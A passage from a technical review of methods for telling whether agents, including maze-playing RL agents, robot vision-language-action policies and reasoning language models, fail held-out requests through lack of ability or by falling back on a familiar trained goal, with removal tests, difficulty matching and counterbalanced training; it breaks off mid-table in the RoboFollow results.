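| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Average number of keys held |

In the third game, the mouse needs a key to open each chest, and only chests earn reward. An agent trained where keys are scarce may keep collecting them long after it has enough.

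The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training and then tested each agent on 256 levels of each kind. With ordinary training, which samples levels at random, agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests did badly on the distinguishing levels until these made up about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. The share needed therefore varies between environments, and the 2% that was enough in CoinRun can't be used as a general rule.

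Poor performance on distinguishing levels could have meant that the agents were incompetent, so the researchers checked two other scores. Reward on levels where the goals agree was high for nearly all the agents, which rules out a failure to learn to navigate mazes. The exception was in Keys and Chests, where agents trained only on levels with plentiful keys did worse when keys were scarce. The default-goal score on distinguishing levels rose where the intended score fell, which rules out a breakdown in navigation on the new levels.

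In Cheese on a Dish, an agent can pass both checks and still be unable to reach cheese that is not on the dish. In the agent's input, one grid shows the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, while six identical grids show the dish. The researchers repeated the dish grid to encourage agents to rely on it. If the cheese always lies on the dish in training, the cheese grid is redundant, and an agent that never learned to use it would still do well on both checks. Like the robot that cannot see blue cups, it would move skilfully towards its default goal but be unable to find the intended one.

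Another of their experiments, in Cheese in the Corner, comes closer to testing the missing ability. They kept the walls and the starting square fixed and tried the cheese in 122 positions. Agents that had trained on more distinguishing levels, or against a more advanced adversary, did well in more of these positions. Each success away from the corner and off the route to it is direct evidence of ability there, but a failure is still ambiguous. Lack of time is seldom the reason for a failure, because the mouse has up to 128 steps to get the cheese and crossing the grid from corner to corner takes only 24 if no wall is in the way. These results cover one wall layout and one trained agent for each training set-up, so they do not show how much performance varies between agents trained the same way.

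### Passing a familiar test without using the goal

A serious drawback of familiar test conditions is that the agent may not need its goal input to succeed. On RoboCasa, the images-only robot policy that Lian and colleagues trained came within 3.2 percentage points of the success rate of the model with instructions. They trained the two models separately, so this does not prove that the full model ignored instructions, but it does show how much success is possible without them. Of the full model's success rate on RoboCasa, only that small gap is evidence that it understood its instructions. On the LIBERO Goal subset, where one scene serves several tasks, the gap was 87.6 points.

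A test of whether an agent understands its goal should compare its score with what an agent could get without the goal. Training a second model to measure this takes a lot of compute. A simpler test is to keep the scene fixed and swap one familiar instruction for another. If the agent's behaviour changes to match, it is using the instruction. A blank instruction is a worse test. The agent has probably never received one, so it may fail just because the input is unfamiliar.

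Success in familiar scenes can also depend on cues that are missing elsewhere. In another pilot, Lian and colleagues trained models on two large sets of robot recordings. The images-only model's error in predicting actions was 0.13, not far from the full model's 0.08. But the images-only model succeeded almost 0% of the time when it controlled a robot in SimplerEnv, where the scenes look different. After a robot passes in a familiar scene, testers should repeat the probe with a familiar goal and the visual changes that the held-out test will introduce.

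### Checking that a language model understood the request

Testers can check whether a language model understood a request by asking it a simpler question about the same request. In an early example, *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that models did well and changed one of the usual assumptions in each. One task was to add in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. A model that got the sum wrong might have been unable to add in base 9, or might have missed that the base had changed. To tell which, the researchers also asked what number comes after a given one. This takes very little arithmetic, but the answer sometimes depends on the base.

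GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, passed the base-9 check 90% of the time. It got only 23.4% of two-digit base-9 sums right, or 38.6% when it reasoned step by step, compared with 100% and 98.2% in base 10. Misunderstanding the request can explain only a small part of that gap. Anthropic's Claude model from the same period passed the check only 47.5% of the time, so its 0.2% score on base-9 sums is little evidence of whether it could add in base 9.

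Even when a model passes the check, a wrong answer may come from inability or from a return to base 10. The answer itself can help show which. In base 9, 27 + 15 is 43. A model that answers 42 has done the sum in base 10, while one that answers 53 has probably made a carrying mistake. Testers should work out the default answer to each question in advance and choose questions where it differs from the right one.

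GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 sums also rose, to 88.4%, when the prompt included 16 worked examples. The examples may have taught it a method or led it to use one it already had, but either way it could add in base 9 with modest help. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar bases may also be inherently harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole original gap.

Their drawing task produced both kinds of failure, which a single success rate would have combined. They asked GPT-4 to write code that drew an object, such as a house, upside down, along with a line at the top of the canvas that would be turned too. In several pictures the house was still upright even though the line was in the right place, so the model had processed the instruction. Other objects were crude or hard to recognise, which suggests that the model's drawing ability had suffered.

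### Models that understand a problem and solve a familiar one instead

Models trained to reason at length before answering gave a clearer example of default behaviour. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on well-known puzzles and mathematics problems, altered so that the familiar solution no longer applied. In one puzzle, the growth of a rabbit population normally follows the Fibonacci sequence, but in the altered version the rabbits are permanently infertile. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and worked out the Fibonacci sequence anyway.

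To separate misunderstanding from this kind of override, Jang and colleagues scored only the attempts in which the model had understood the altered conditions:

$$\text{accuracy given understanding} = \frac{\text{attempts understood and answered correctly}}{\text{attempts understood}}$$

Another language model judged understanding by reading the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B, a model that can answer with or without extended reasoning, had these results on the altered puzzles:

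| Qwen3-32B | Understood the conditions | Correct, of all attempts | Correct, of those understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extended reasoning | 84.2% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| With extended reasoning | 96.3% | 37.2% | 38.3% |

The comparison is strong evidence against simple inability, because the same network solved far more of the puzzles when it did not reason at length. Misunderstanding does not explain the gap either, since the model showed better understanding when it reasoned at length. The judge may have overrated that understanding, as a model can repeat a condition without grasping what follows from it. But the gap between the modes is about as large when all attempts count, so it does not depend on the judge's assessments.

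Jang and colleagues also measured how far the reasoning drifted towards the original problem. They compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems, and calculated the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy held up until this share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. Unlike a wrong answer alone, this measure is evidence of what the model was pursuing.

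Telling the model that the problem contained no typos and that it should follow the instructions helped only partly. On altered competition problems, the best such hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy given understanding from 33.3% to 45.3%. Cutting its reasoning short raised that figure to 53.7% but reduced accuracy on the original problems from 75.4% to 31.1%, so an intervention that weakens a default can also damage ability. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) also describes reasoning models as frequently overriding explicit constraints, and proposes inserting text that redirects the reasoning instead of just stopping it.

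Models without extended reasoning have the same problem. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 riddles with altered versions that have the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. With extended reasoning switched off, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the originals correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions. People answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly, so the altered versions were not harder in any ordinary sense.

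Two further results from this experiment point to a default. Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. And the better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the original right and the altered version wrong, which a general weakness at word problems would not produce.

Extended reasoning does not always hurt performance. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) altered the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show, so that switching became the wrong choice. Several models still advised switching. Across the altered versions of classic problems, models without step-by-step reasoning did worst, the opposite of the Qwen3-32B result. Testers should therefore run the competence probe and the held-out test in the same reasoning mode, or they may credit a model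 with an ability it has only in the other mode.

*Code over Words* (2026) used games whose rules sometimes contradict the usual meanings of words, as in "Wall is Pass", which lets a player walk through walls. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded on 57.78% of tasks when the rules fitted the usual meanings and on 13.33% when they did not. A method that turned the rules into code and used a separate planner to find a route succeeded on 75.56% of the contradictory tasks. This suggests that interpreting the rules was a large part of the difficulty, but it does not show that the language model could have planned the route, because the separate planner did so.

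### When the comprehension check itself misleads

An agent may seem to lack an ability because the testers' instructions were unclear. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), researchers gave models engineering problems about loaded beams. Some contained a flaw that made one of four requested answers invalid, and the model was supposed to notice and decline. The original instructions said to reply "cannot solve" only if the model could not give a valid answer, which was confusing when three of the four answers were valid. Under these instructions, Claude Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 flawed problems. It rejected 10 after the researchers reworded the instructions, and 14 when it could accept or decline each answer separately. In five of the remaining six cases, it pointed out the flaw but gave the invalid answer anyway. A tester who saw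 only the results from the original instructions might have concluded that the model could detect just 15% of the flaws.

Asking a model to state a rule can mislead in the other direction, because the model may fail to state a rule it can apply. The models in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* applied one of their two new rules in at least 86% of answers to fresh questions about it. When the researchers asked for the rules directly, none of nine answers stated either rule. A safer test of understanding is a simple task whose answer depends on the request, as when Wu and colleagues asked for the next number in base 9.

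### Supplying a missing ability

When a probe suggests that an agent lacks an ability, testers can supply what that ability would have produced and see whether the agent then succeeds. *AuDiR* (2026) does this with questions about sounds. The model first answers unaided, then with the rule it needs, and then with a description of what it should have heard. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 59 of 201 questions correctly unaided, another 20 with the rule, and the remaining 122 with the description. No question was still wrong after the description, so the model could apply the information it was given, and most of its failures suggest a problem with hearing rather than reasoning. However, the aid that fixed an answer does not necessarily show why the model got it wrong. On 36 of the questions, the model stated a different rule when asked for one, yet it answered 55.6% of them correctly without help.

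Wrong hints are a useful control in tests that give models correct ones. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, divided 10 tasks involving images and video into 46 smaller ones. They gave 12 models correct answers to the earlier steps, wrong answers to those steps, or no help. On tasks that called for higher-level reasoning, correct answers raised average accuracy from 41% to 72% and removed 54% of the errors. On spatial and temporal tasks, about three quarters of the errors remained, so the models had trouble with the final step. But wrong answers also improved higher-level reasoning in 10 of the 12 models, so some of the benefit of a hint may come from seeing the problem set out in steps, whether or not the answers are correct.

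The weakest ability may not be the one causing the failure. Hu and colleagues found that supplying the single most useful step gave 84% of the gain from supplying every step, but that step was rarely the one on which unaided models scored lowest. A robot may judge distances poorly but fail to fetch the blue cup for another reason, so engineers should supply each ability in turn before deciding which to train.

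The cup robot's engineers might draw a bright box around the blue cup in the camera image. If the robot still brings the red cup, trouble spotting the blue one is a less likely explanation, provided the robot can use such a box. If it brings the blue cup, the box may have helped the robot see it, or the robot may just fetch whatever has a box around it. The engineers can find out by asking for the blue cup again with the box around a green bowl. If the robot now brings the bowl, it is following the box, and its earlier success is not evidence that it understood the request.

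## Taking the familiar goal's object out of the scene

Competence probes mostly use familiar goals, so they don't show whether the agent can reach the held-out goal itself. A removal test checks this more directly: testers take away the object the agent usually goes for, repeat the held-out request, and see whether success rises. The cup robot's engineers would take the red cup off the table and ask for the blue cup again. If the robot now fetches the blue cup, with no retraining or rewording of the request, it already had the ability to do so, and the red cup had been drawing it away.

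That conclusion depends on what remains on the table. If the blue cup is the only object left, a robot that picks up whatever it sees will succeed even if the request has no effect on its behavior. The engineers should leave several other objects in place and ask for each in turn.

### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran a removal test on VLAs. The test was part of their study of LIBERO-CF (short for "counterfactual"), a benchmark that keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but gives the robot different instructions. Each instruction can be carried out in its scene, but the robot rarely or never received it there during fine-tuning, the last stage of training.

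| Suite | Tasks | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 15 | The target was only a background object in training |
| CF-Object | 10 | The instruction names a different object |
| CF-Long | 10 | The task has several steps and new targets |
| CF-OOD | 15 | The target never appeared in fine-tuning |

The researchers ran 50 trials per task and gave each model two scores. "Grounding" is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the target object, and "success" is the share in which the robot completes the task. They calculated both scores for the requested task ("faithful" behaviour) and for the scene's original training task ("biased" behaviour). A trial in which the robot touches both objects counts toward both grounding rates, so they can add up to more than 100%.

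The main experiments used OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, three widely used VLAs, in their official versions for LIBERO. These are the averages over the four suites:

| Model | Touched requested object | Touched training object | Completed requested task | Completed training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

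All three models completed the old task far more often than the requested one. As with the CoinRun agent that ran on to the end of the level, this result rules out a general loss of skill but doesn't show whether the robot could have completed the requested task.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in four models, including two that also learn to predict how a scene will change. In LIBERO's Object scenes, they asked for a different object that the robot could see and reach. The robot went towards the original target in between 86.5% and 98.3% of trials, and towards the requested one in at most 13.0%. Two of the models showed much the same preference on real robots.

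### What the scene alone makes a robot do

Fang and colleagues also deleted the instruction and ran the models on LIBERO's ordinary tasks. These models had been trained with instructions, whereas Lian and colleagues had trained separate models without them.

| Model | With instruction | Without instruction | Without instruction, Goal subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
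| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 often performed the training task when they saw a familiar scene, even with a blank instruction. π0's low score may only reflect how unfamiliar a blank instruction is. In the Goal subset, ten tasks share one scene, so a robot that always did the same task would score 10%, about what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored. When Fang and colleagues supplied the instruction but no images, performance fell to near zero, as expected, because the robot could not see.

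They then mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper across 50 trials of pick-and-place tasks from CF-Spatial. With the training instruction, the grasps formed a tight cluster around the training object. With no instruction, most still centred on that object. With a new instruction, they spread over both the training object and the requested one. The instruction had some effect on π0.5, but often not enough to overcome its default.

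### The removal result

For the removal test, Fang and colleagues took the training-task objects out of the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the new instructions. They call the resulting suite CF-Focused.

| Model | Grounding, full scene | Grounding, object removed | Success, full scene | Success, object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
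| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Both scores rose for every model, and average success doubled. The OpenVLA-OFT result shows why the test is useful. The same network completed 1.1% of the tasks with the training object present and about one in seven with it removed. From the first result alone, a reader would probably have concluded that it could not do these tasks at all.

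With 750 independent trials, a measured success rate would usually fall within four percentage points of the true one, so the rises are too large to be chance variation between trials. But trials of the same task resemble each other, and the paper gives no error bars for this comparison, so a few of the 15 tasks could account for much of the rise. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent run of π0.5 on CF-Spatial with 24.7% success, almost the same as the original 24.4%. This confirms the success rate before the object was removed, but not the effect of removing it.

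### Why many trials still failed

Average success was still only 40% after removal. Assuming that a robot must touch an object to complete a task with it, the two scores divide the trials as follows:

| Model, object removed | Never touched requested object | Touched it but did not finish | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68.1% | 17.5% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 7.3% | 41.6% | 51.1% |
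| π0.5 | 31.5% | 14.1% | 54.4% |

π0 almost always touched the requested object but often failed to finish, which suggests trouble with gripping or placing it. Some of those touches may have been accidental knocks, however, since any contact counts. OpenVLA-OFT usually never touched the requested object. It may have been unable to recognise the object or understand the request, or it may have had another default that removal did not affect.

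Fang and colleagues' experiments with a real robot arm show how different such failures can be. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration each of most other tasks, then ran ten trials per instruction. In one scene, three white cups stood in a row, and the task with 20 demonstrations was to pick up the middle one. When they asked for the left cup, the robot picked up the middle cup in eight trials. The cups were identical, so gripping the left one was unlikely to be the main difficulty.

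In another scene, the well-practised task was to stack cups, and the new instruction was to put the cup in a basket. The robot attempted the right task in all ten trials but succeeded in only two. It never defaulted to stacking, so the eight failures were probably due to lack of skill.

### Controlling for clutter and a clearer path

Taking an object away also makes a scene less cluttered. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports that success fell by more than half when five or more other objects stood near the target, and grasping the wrong object accounted for almost all of the drop. *LENS* (2026) reports a similar experiment in LIBERO's Spatial scenes, where extra copies of the goal object cut π0.5's success from 85% to 50%, and removing irrelevant objects from the camera image raised it to 69%. A robot can therefore reach for a wrong object without having a default goal, and removing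 one wrong object leaves fewer for it to grasp by mistake.

Removing the familiar object may also clear the arm's path. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) compared six ways of adding a distracting object, and obstructing the arm's path caused the second-largest drop in success. If the red cup stands between the robot and the blue cup, removing it makes the blue cup easier to reach even for a robot that has no preference for red.

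Testers can control for both effects by adding a third condition that leaves the familiar object in place and removes the same number of irrelevant objects. These should be about as large as the familiar object and about as close to the target and the arm's path. Suppose the cup robot fetches the blue cup in 10% of trials with everything on the table, 60% without the red cup and 20% without a green bowl. Removing any similar object seems to add about 10 percentage points, so about 40 of the 50 points gained come from removing the red cup specifically. Both reduced scenes contain the same number of objects, so a robot that guesses would improve equally in both.

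Fang and colleagues do not report this control. Clutter is unlikely to explain their whole result, because they removed the objects the robots had been going for. In the full CF-Spatial scenes, OpenVLA-OFT touched the training object in 84.7% of trials and π0.5 in 61.3%. But without the control, it is unclear how much of the 20-point rise in average success came from removing the default goal.

They also do not report running CF-Focused with a blank instruction. Without the training object, a robot may turn to whichever remaining object it favors most, and sometimes that will happen to be the requested one.

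The effect of clutter also varies. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, to pick up a named object from a table of randomly placed objects. It succeeded in 2% of trials with five objects on the table, 2% with two, and 15% with one. Reducing clutter helped only when the robot no longer had to choose, although at such low success rates, 100 trials per condition could easily miss a small benefit from going from five objects to two. The rise to 15% is evidence of some skill at picking things up, but a robot can pick up the only object on the table without following the instruction, so a removal test should always leave at least two objects.

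Engineers can also separate attraction from obstruction by editing the camera image. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) describes software that replaces distracting objects in the image with background while they stay on the table. If the cup robot succeeds when the red cup is erased this way, a clearer path cannot be the reason, because the cup is still there. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the arm might hit the cup missing from the image. The engineers could also move the red cup to a far corner, where it is visible but out of the way. If the robot goes to the corner to get it, obstruction was not the main problem.

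### Defaults that survive removal

Removing the object works only if the default depends on it. The CoinRun agent's default was to move right, so testers have nothing to remove. A robot may also default to a place or movement. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked a robot for a bottle of salad dressing after taking the bottle out of the scene. The arm still went to the bottle's usual position and grasped at the air.

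Zhang and colleagues measured how common such defaults are. They swapped the requested object with another, kept the instruction the same and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of their six VLAs closed it at the requested object's old place in 796 of 800 trials, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old place in 121 of 200 trials and found the moved object in 42.

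In a second experiment, they left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. They chose scenes where the requested object was in a different position than during training.

| Model | Went to the place of the scene's usual task | Went to the requested object's training place | Went to the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
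| SmolVLA | 167 of 200 | 30 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 of 200 | 197 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 3 of 200 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 36 of 200 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models mostly ignored the change of instruction. The other three responded by going to where the named object used to stand. Removing the object of the scene's usual task might make little difference to these three, because the arm was usually heading somewhere else.

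The π0.5 result looks inconsistent with that of Jiang and colleagues, who found that 86.5% of the model's trials went towards the original target. Part of the explanation may be that training targets in LIBERO's Object scenes stand in one of only two places, so the original target will often be where the requested object stood in training. An arm that goes there could be following either the original target or the requested object's old position. To tell which, testers need scenes in which those two positions differ.

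Place defaults may also explain why OpenVLA-OFT so often missed the requested object in CF-Focused, though Zhang and colleagues tested the model in different scenes. A default can also be tied to an object. In a stress test from *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), a policy chose the wrong object but then followed it to a new position.

If success does not rise after removal, then, the robot may still have the ability. Removal can even make the task harder, because a robot that always saw a red cup in training now faces an unfamiliar table. Testers should record where the gripper first closes as well as whether the robot succeeds:

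| What the robot does once the red cup is gone | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Brings the blue cup, and other objects when asked for them | It had the ability, and the red cup displaced it |
| Brings the blue cup whatever the request | It can fetch the cup but may not understand the request |
| Closes its gripper where the red cup used to stand | Its default is a place or a movement, so its ability remains untested |
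| Reaches for the blue cup and drops it | It has trouble with gripping or carrying |
| Moves without any clear target | It lacks an ability, or the changed scene has confused it |

In the third case, the engineers could put the blue cup where the red one used to stand. If the robot brings the blue cup, it can grip and carry one. But this doesn't show that it can find one, because it may have reached for the place rather than the cup.

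### Adding the familiar object to a scene where the agent succeeds

In the converse test, the engineers first find a scene without a red cup in which the robot reliably fetches the blue cup, and brings other objects when asked for those. Then they add a red cup and ask for the blue cup again. If the robot now brings the red cup, the cause cannot be a basic inability to fetch the blue one, because it has already done so. This is stronger evidence than a rise in success after removing the red cup, since the engineers establish the ability before they add the red cup. But they can run the test only if they can find such a scene.

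Adding an object also adds clutter and may block the path, so this test needs a control too. The engineers should add a bowl of similar size in some trials. They should also vary the position, because in *LIBERO-VPro* a distractor in the target's familiar place did the most damage, while robots more often kept to the target when the distractor merely resembled it in colour or shape. Crossing the two factors gives four conditions, with different predictions for success on the blue cup:

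| Added object | If red cups attract the robot | If anything in the red cup's usual place attracts it | If any extra object confuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup in its usual place | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Red cup elsewhere | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Bowl in the red cup's usual place | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Bowl elsewhere | No change | No change | Falls |

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports a similar experiment, which placed one, four or seven distractors around a target, drawn from eight objects the robots had trained on. Earlier VLAs succeeded at least 80% of the time with no distractors but fell below 10% as the number of distractors grew. The robots could evidently pick up the targets, so the added objects caused the failures. However, the scene without distractors held only one object, so success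 there did not require following the instruction. And because all the distractors were familiar, the drop could be a response to clutter in general. Testing for a default would also have required a scene with the same number of unfamiliar objects.

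## Matching the difficulty of familiar and held-out goals

Taking the red cup off the table removes the robot's default, but it can also make the blue cup easier to reach. Differences in difficulty cause a similar problem whenever testers compare a familiar goal with a held-out one. Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of trials with a red cup on the table and in 20% with a blue cup on a high shelf. The drop could occur because the robot ignores the word "blue", or because it tries for the blue cup every time but can rarely reach the shelf. Counting the red cups it brings back only partly distinguishes these explanations, because a robot that gave up on the shelf might also return with a red cup.

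An unusually easy held-out goal can mislead testers too. If the blue cup is in front of the red one, a robot heading for the familiar red cup may pick up the blue one by accident, and the testers will miss its collapse to the default goal. A matched-difficulty control guards against both errors by comparing familiar and held-out goals that are otherwise equally hard.

### What to match

| Feature | An unmatched test | A matched test |
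|---|---|---|
| Path length | The blue cup stands twice as far away | Both cups take turns in the same positions |
| Number of steps | The blue cup is in a closed drawer | Both cups stand in the open, or both are in drawers |
| Obstacles | A box blocks the way to the blue cup | The same box blocks the way to either cup |
| Visibility | The blue cup is in shadow | Both cups have the same lighting and stand out equally from the table |
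| Type of movement | The blue cup has a handle and the red one does not | Both cups have the same shape, size and weight |
| Familiarity of the object | The robot has never seen a blue cup | Blue cups appeared in training, but never as the goal |
| Wording of the request | "Fetch the red cup" and "bring me the one that isn't red" | Only the colour word changes |
| Chance of accidental success | The blue cup is one of five objects and the red cup one of two | Each cup has the same number of objects around it |

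The last row matters because a robot that grabs objects at random would succeed half the time with two objects and a fifth of the time with five.

Object familiarity is harder to match than path length. If blue cups never appeared in training, the robot faces an unfamiliar object as well as an unfamiliar goal, and either could cause it to fail. Engineers can avoid this by putting blue cups in training scenes without ever asking for them, or by having the new request target an object the robot has already learned to fetch.

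The wording of a request can matter as much as the physical difficulty of the task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a VLA that the company developed after π0.5. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task missing from its training, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better with step-by-step instructions. In an early version of the experiment, half an hour's work on the wording raised the success rate from 5% to 95%, a researcher told BusinessGhana in *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can figure out tasks*. A tester who compared the first wording with well-tested requests for familiar tasks would have greatly overestimated the effect of the new goal. But detailed instructions can also reduce the planning the robot has to do, so testers should give the same amount of detail for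 both goals.

### Measuring difficulty without the tested agent

The tested agent's success rate is a poor measure of difficulty, because collapse lowers it too. In simple environments, an exact solver can calculate the best possible result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a graph algorithm to find the highest expected reward any agent could achieve on each maze level. Some of their test levels had no solution, so even a perfect agent would have failed them. Testers can also use a solver to match levels, for example by pairing a familiar level whose shortest route takes 14 steps with a held-out level whose shortest route also takes 14.

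An exact solver has complete information about the maze and never makes a mistake, so two levels with equally long routes may still differ in difficulty for a neural network. A better guide is the ceiling, which is the success rate of a second agent with the same design and amount of training that trains directly on the held-out goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained some agents only on distinguishing levels, and those agents' success rates provide a ceiling for their mazes. If the ceiling is 93% for blue cups and 95% for red ones, the two goals are about equally hard for robots of this kind. If it is 40% for blue cups, the original robot's failures are much less surprising. However, the ceiling measures what a robot can achieve after practicing the held-out goals, not what the original robot can already do.

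Where neither a solver nor a second agent is practical, people can provide a reference point. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, had the model fold shirts using two heavy industrial arms. Its training included folding with smaller arms but not with these. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators who had also never folded a shirt with these arms succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. Since skilled people failed about as often as the model, its failures may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than poor generalization. Operators who had practised on the large arms would probably have done better, so 80.6% isn't a true ceiling.

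### Exchanging the familiar and held-out goals

Engineers can also cancel out a difference in difficulty without measuring it first. In counterbalanced training, they train two agents and exchange the familiar and held-out goals between them. Robot A learns to fetch red cups, robot B learns to fetch blue cups, and both then receive requests for each colour. Suppose these are the success rates:

| | Asked for red | Asked for blue | Familiar minus held-out |
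|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, trained on red | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Robot B, trained on blue | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

Let $F$ be the number of points that familiarity adds to success, and $D$ the number of points by which red cups are easier than blue ones. For robot A, the familiar goal is also the easier one, so the two effects add up. For robot B, the familiar goal is the harder one, so they work against each other:

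$$F + D = 60, \qquad F - D = 20$$

Adding the equations gives $2F = 80$, so familiarity adds 40 points. Subtracting them gives $2D = 40$, so red cups are 20 points easier. An engineer who tested only robot A would have attributed all 60 points to the goal being unfamiliar.

The table also shows why difficulty cancels. Robots succeed with red cups 90% of the time when red is familiar and 50% when it is held out. For blue cups, the rates are 70% and 30%. Each comparison uses the same cup in the same place, so distance, weight and visibility cannot explain the 40-point difference.

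The calculation assumes that familiarity adds the same number of points to both goals, but this assumption fails near 0% and 100%. If the blue cup were out of reach, both robots would score 0% on it. Robot A's gap would be 90 points and robot B's would be minus 50, for an average of 20, even though familiarity adds 40 points for the red cup. Familiarity may also matter more as tasks get harder. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 sums with more digits, its accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases. Engineers should therefore choose goals of moderate difficulty and check each goal's results as well as the average.

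Two agents may also differ by chance, because training the same network twice can produce different behaviour. Engineers need several agents of each kind to be confident in the result. With large robot policies, they can reduce the amount of training by starting from one pretrained model and swapping the goals only during fine-tuning, as long as neither goal was common in the pretraining data.

Counterbalancing does not show how much of the 40 points comes from collapse. Robot A has practised recognising red cups and responding to the word "red", so it may be unable to do the same for blue. The engineers should also record which cup each robot brings. If robot A brings red cups when asked for blue and robot B brings blue cups when asked for red, the default depends on training. If both bring red cups, red may be easier to see.

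### RoboFollow: the same movements with different instructions

*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot benchmark that matches many of these features. Its four simulated scenes test spatial relations, object properties, constraints on how the robot moves, and simple logic such as "if" and "not". Each scene allows several tasks, so a robot cannot tell from the image alone which one to do.

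Guo and colleagues measure this ambiguity as "scene entropy". If $T$ is the task and $S$ the starting scene, then

$$H(T \mid S) = \sum_s p(s)\,h_s, \qquad h_s = \sum_t p(t \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(t \mid s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene $s$, $p(t \mid s)$ is the share of those that show task $t$, and $h_s$ is the task entropy for scene $s$ alone. The result is the average uncertainty about the task, in bits, given only the scene. It is a version of the limit that Lian and colleagues put on how much a robot's actions can depend on its instructions.

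RoboFollow has 75 training tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Four starting configurations have 16 tasks each, one has seven and one has four. A configuration with 16 equally common tasks has an entropy of $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. The one with seven tasks has about 2.807 bits and the one with four has 2. Weighting each configuration by its number of tasks gives the average:

$$\frac{(64 \times 4) + (7 \times 2.807) + (4 \times 2)}{75} \approx 3.782$$

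This is about as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. LIBERO's average is 0.880 bits, equivalent to a choice among fewer than two equally likely tasks. Nearly all of it comes from the Goal subset, since the Spatial and Object subsets have zero entropy. When entropy is high, a policy that ignores instructions does badly in training, but this doesn't ensure that the robot will interpret new ones correctly.

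The benchmark has four test levels:

| Level | Scene | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | As in training | As in training |
| L1 | Objects have changed places | As in training |
| L2 | As in training | A new combination of familiar words |
| L3 | Objects have changed places | A new combination of familiar words |

For example, a robot learns to pick up "the block to the right of the red ball". At L1, the red and green balls have swapped places, so the phrase now refers to a different block. At L2, the balls are back in place and the robot must pick up "the block to the left of the red cylinder", which is the original block. The robot has practised this exact movement in the same scene, so path length, obstacles and visibility all match. At every level, Guo and colleagues use only movements that the robot saw in training.

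They also score intent and execution separately. The Intent Score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place or route, even if it fumbles. The Execution Score measures whether it completes the physical steps. Both scores give partial credit, and a fifth of each depends on the robot doing nothing unrelated after it finishes.

These are π0.5's scores in the first two scenes, together with its Intent Score when it received no written instruction:

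| Scene and level | Intent | Execution | Intent without an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations, L0 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 16.0% |
| Spatial relations, L1 | 45.5% | 43.8% | 0.5% |
| Spatial relations, L2 | 58.0% | 58.0% | 16.6% |
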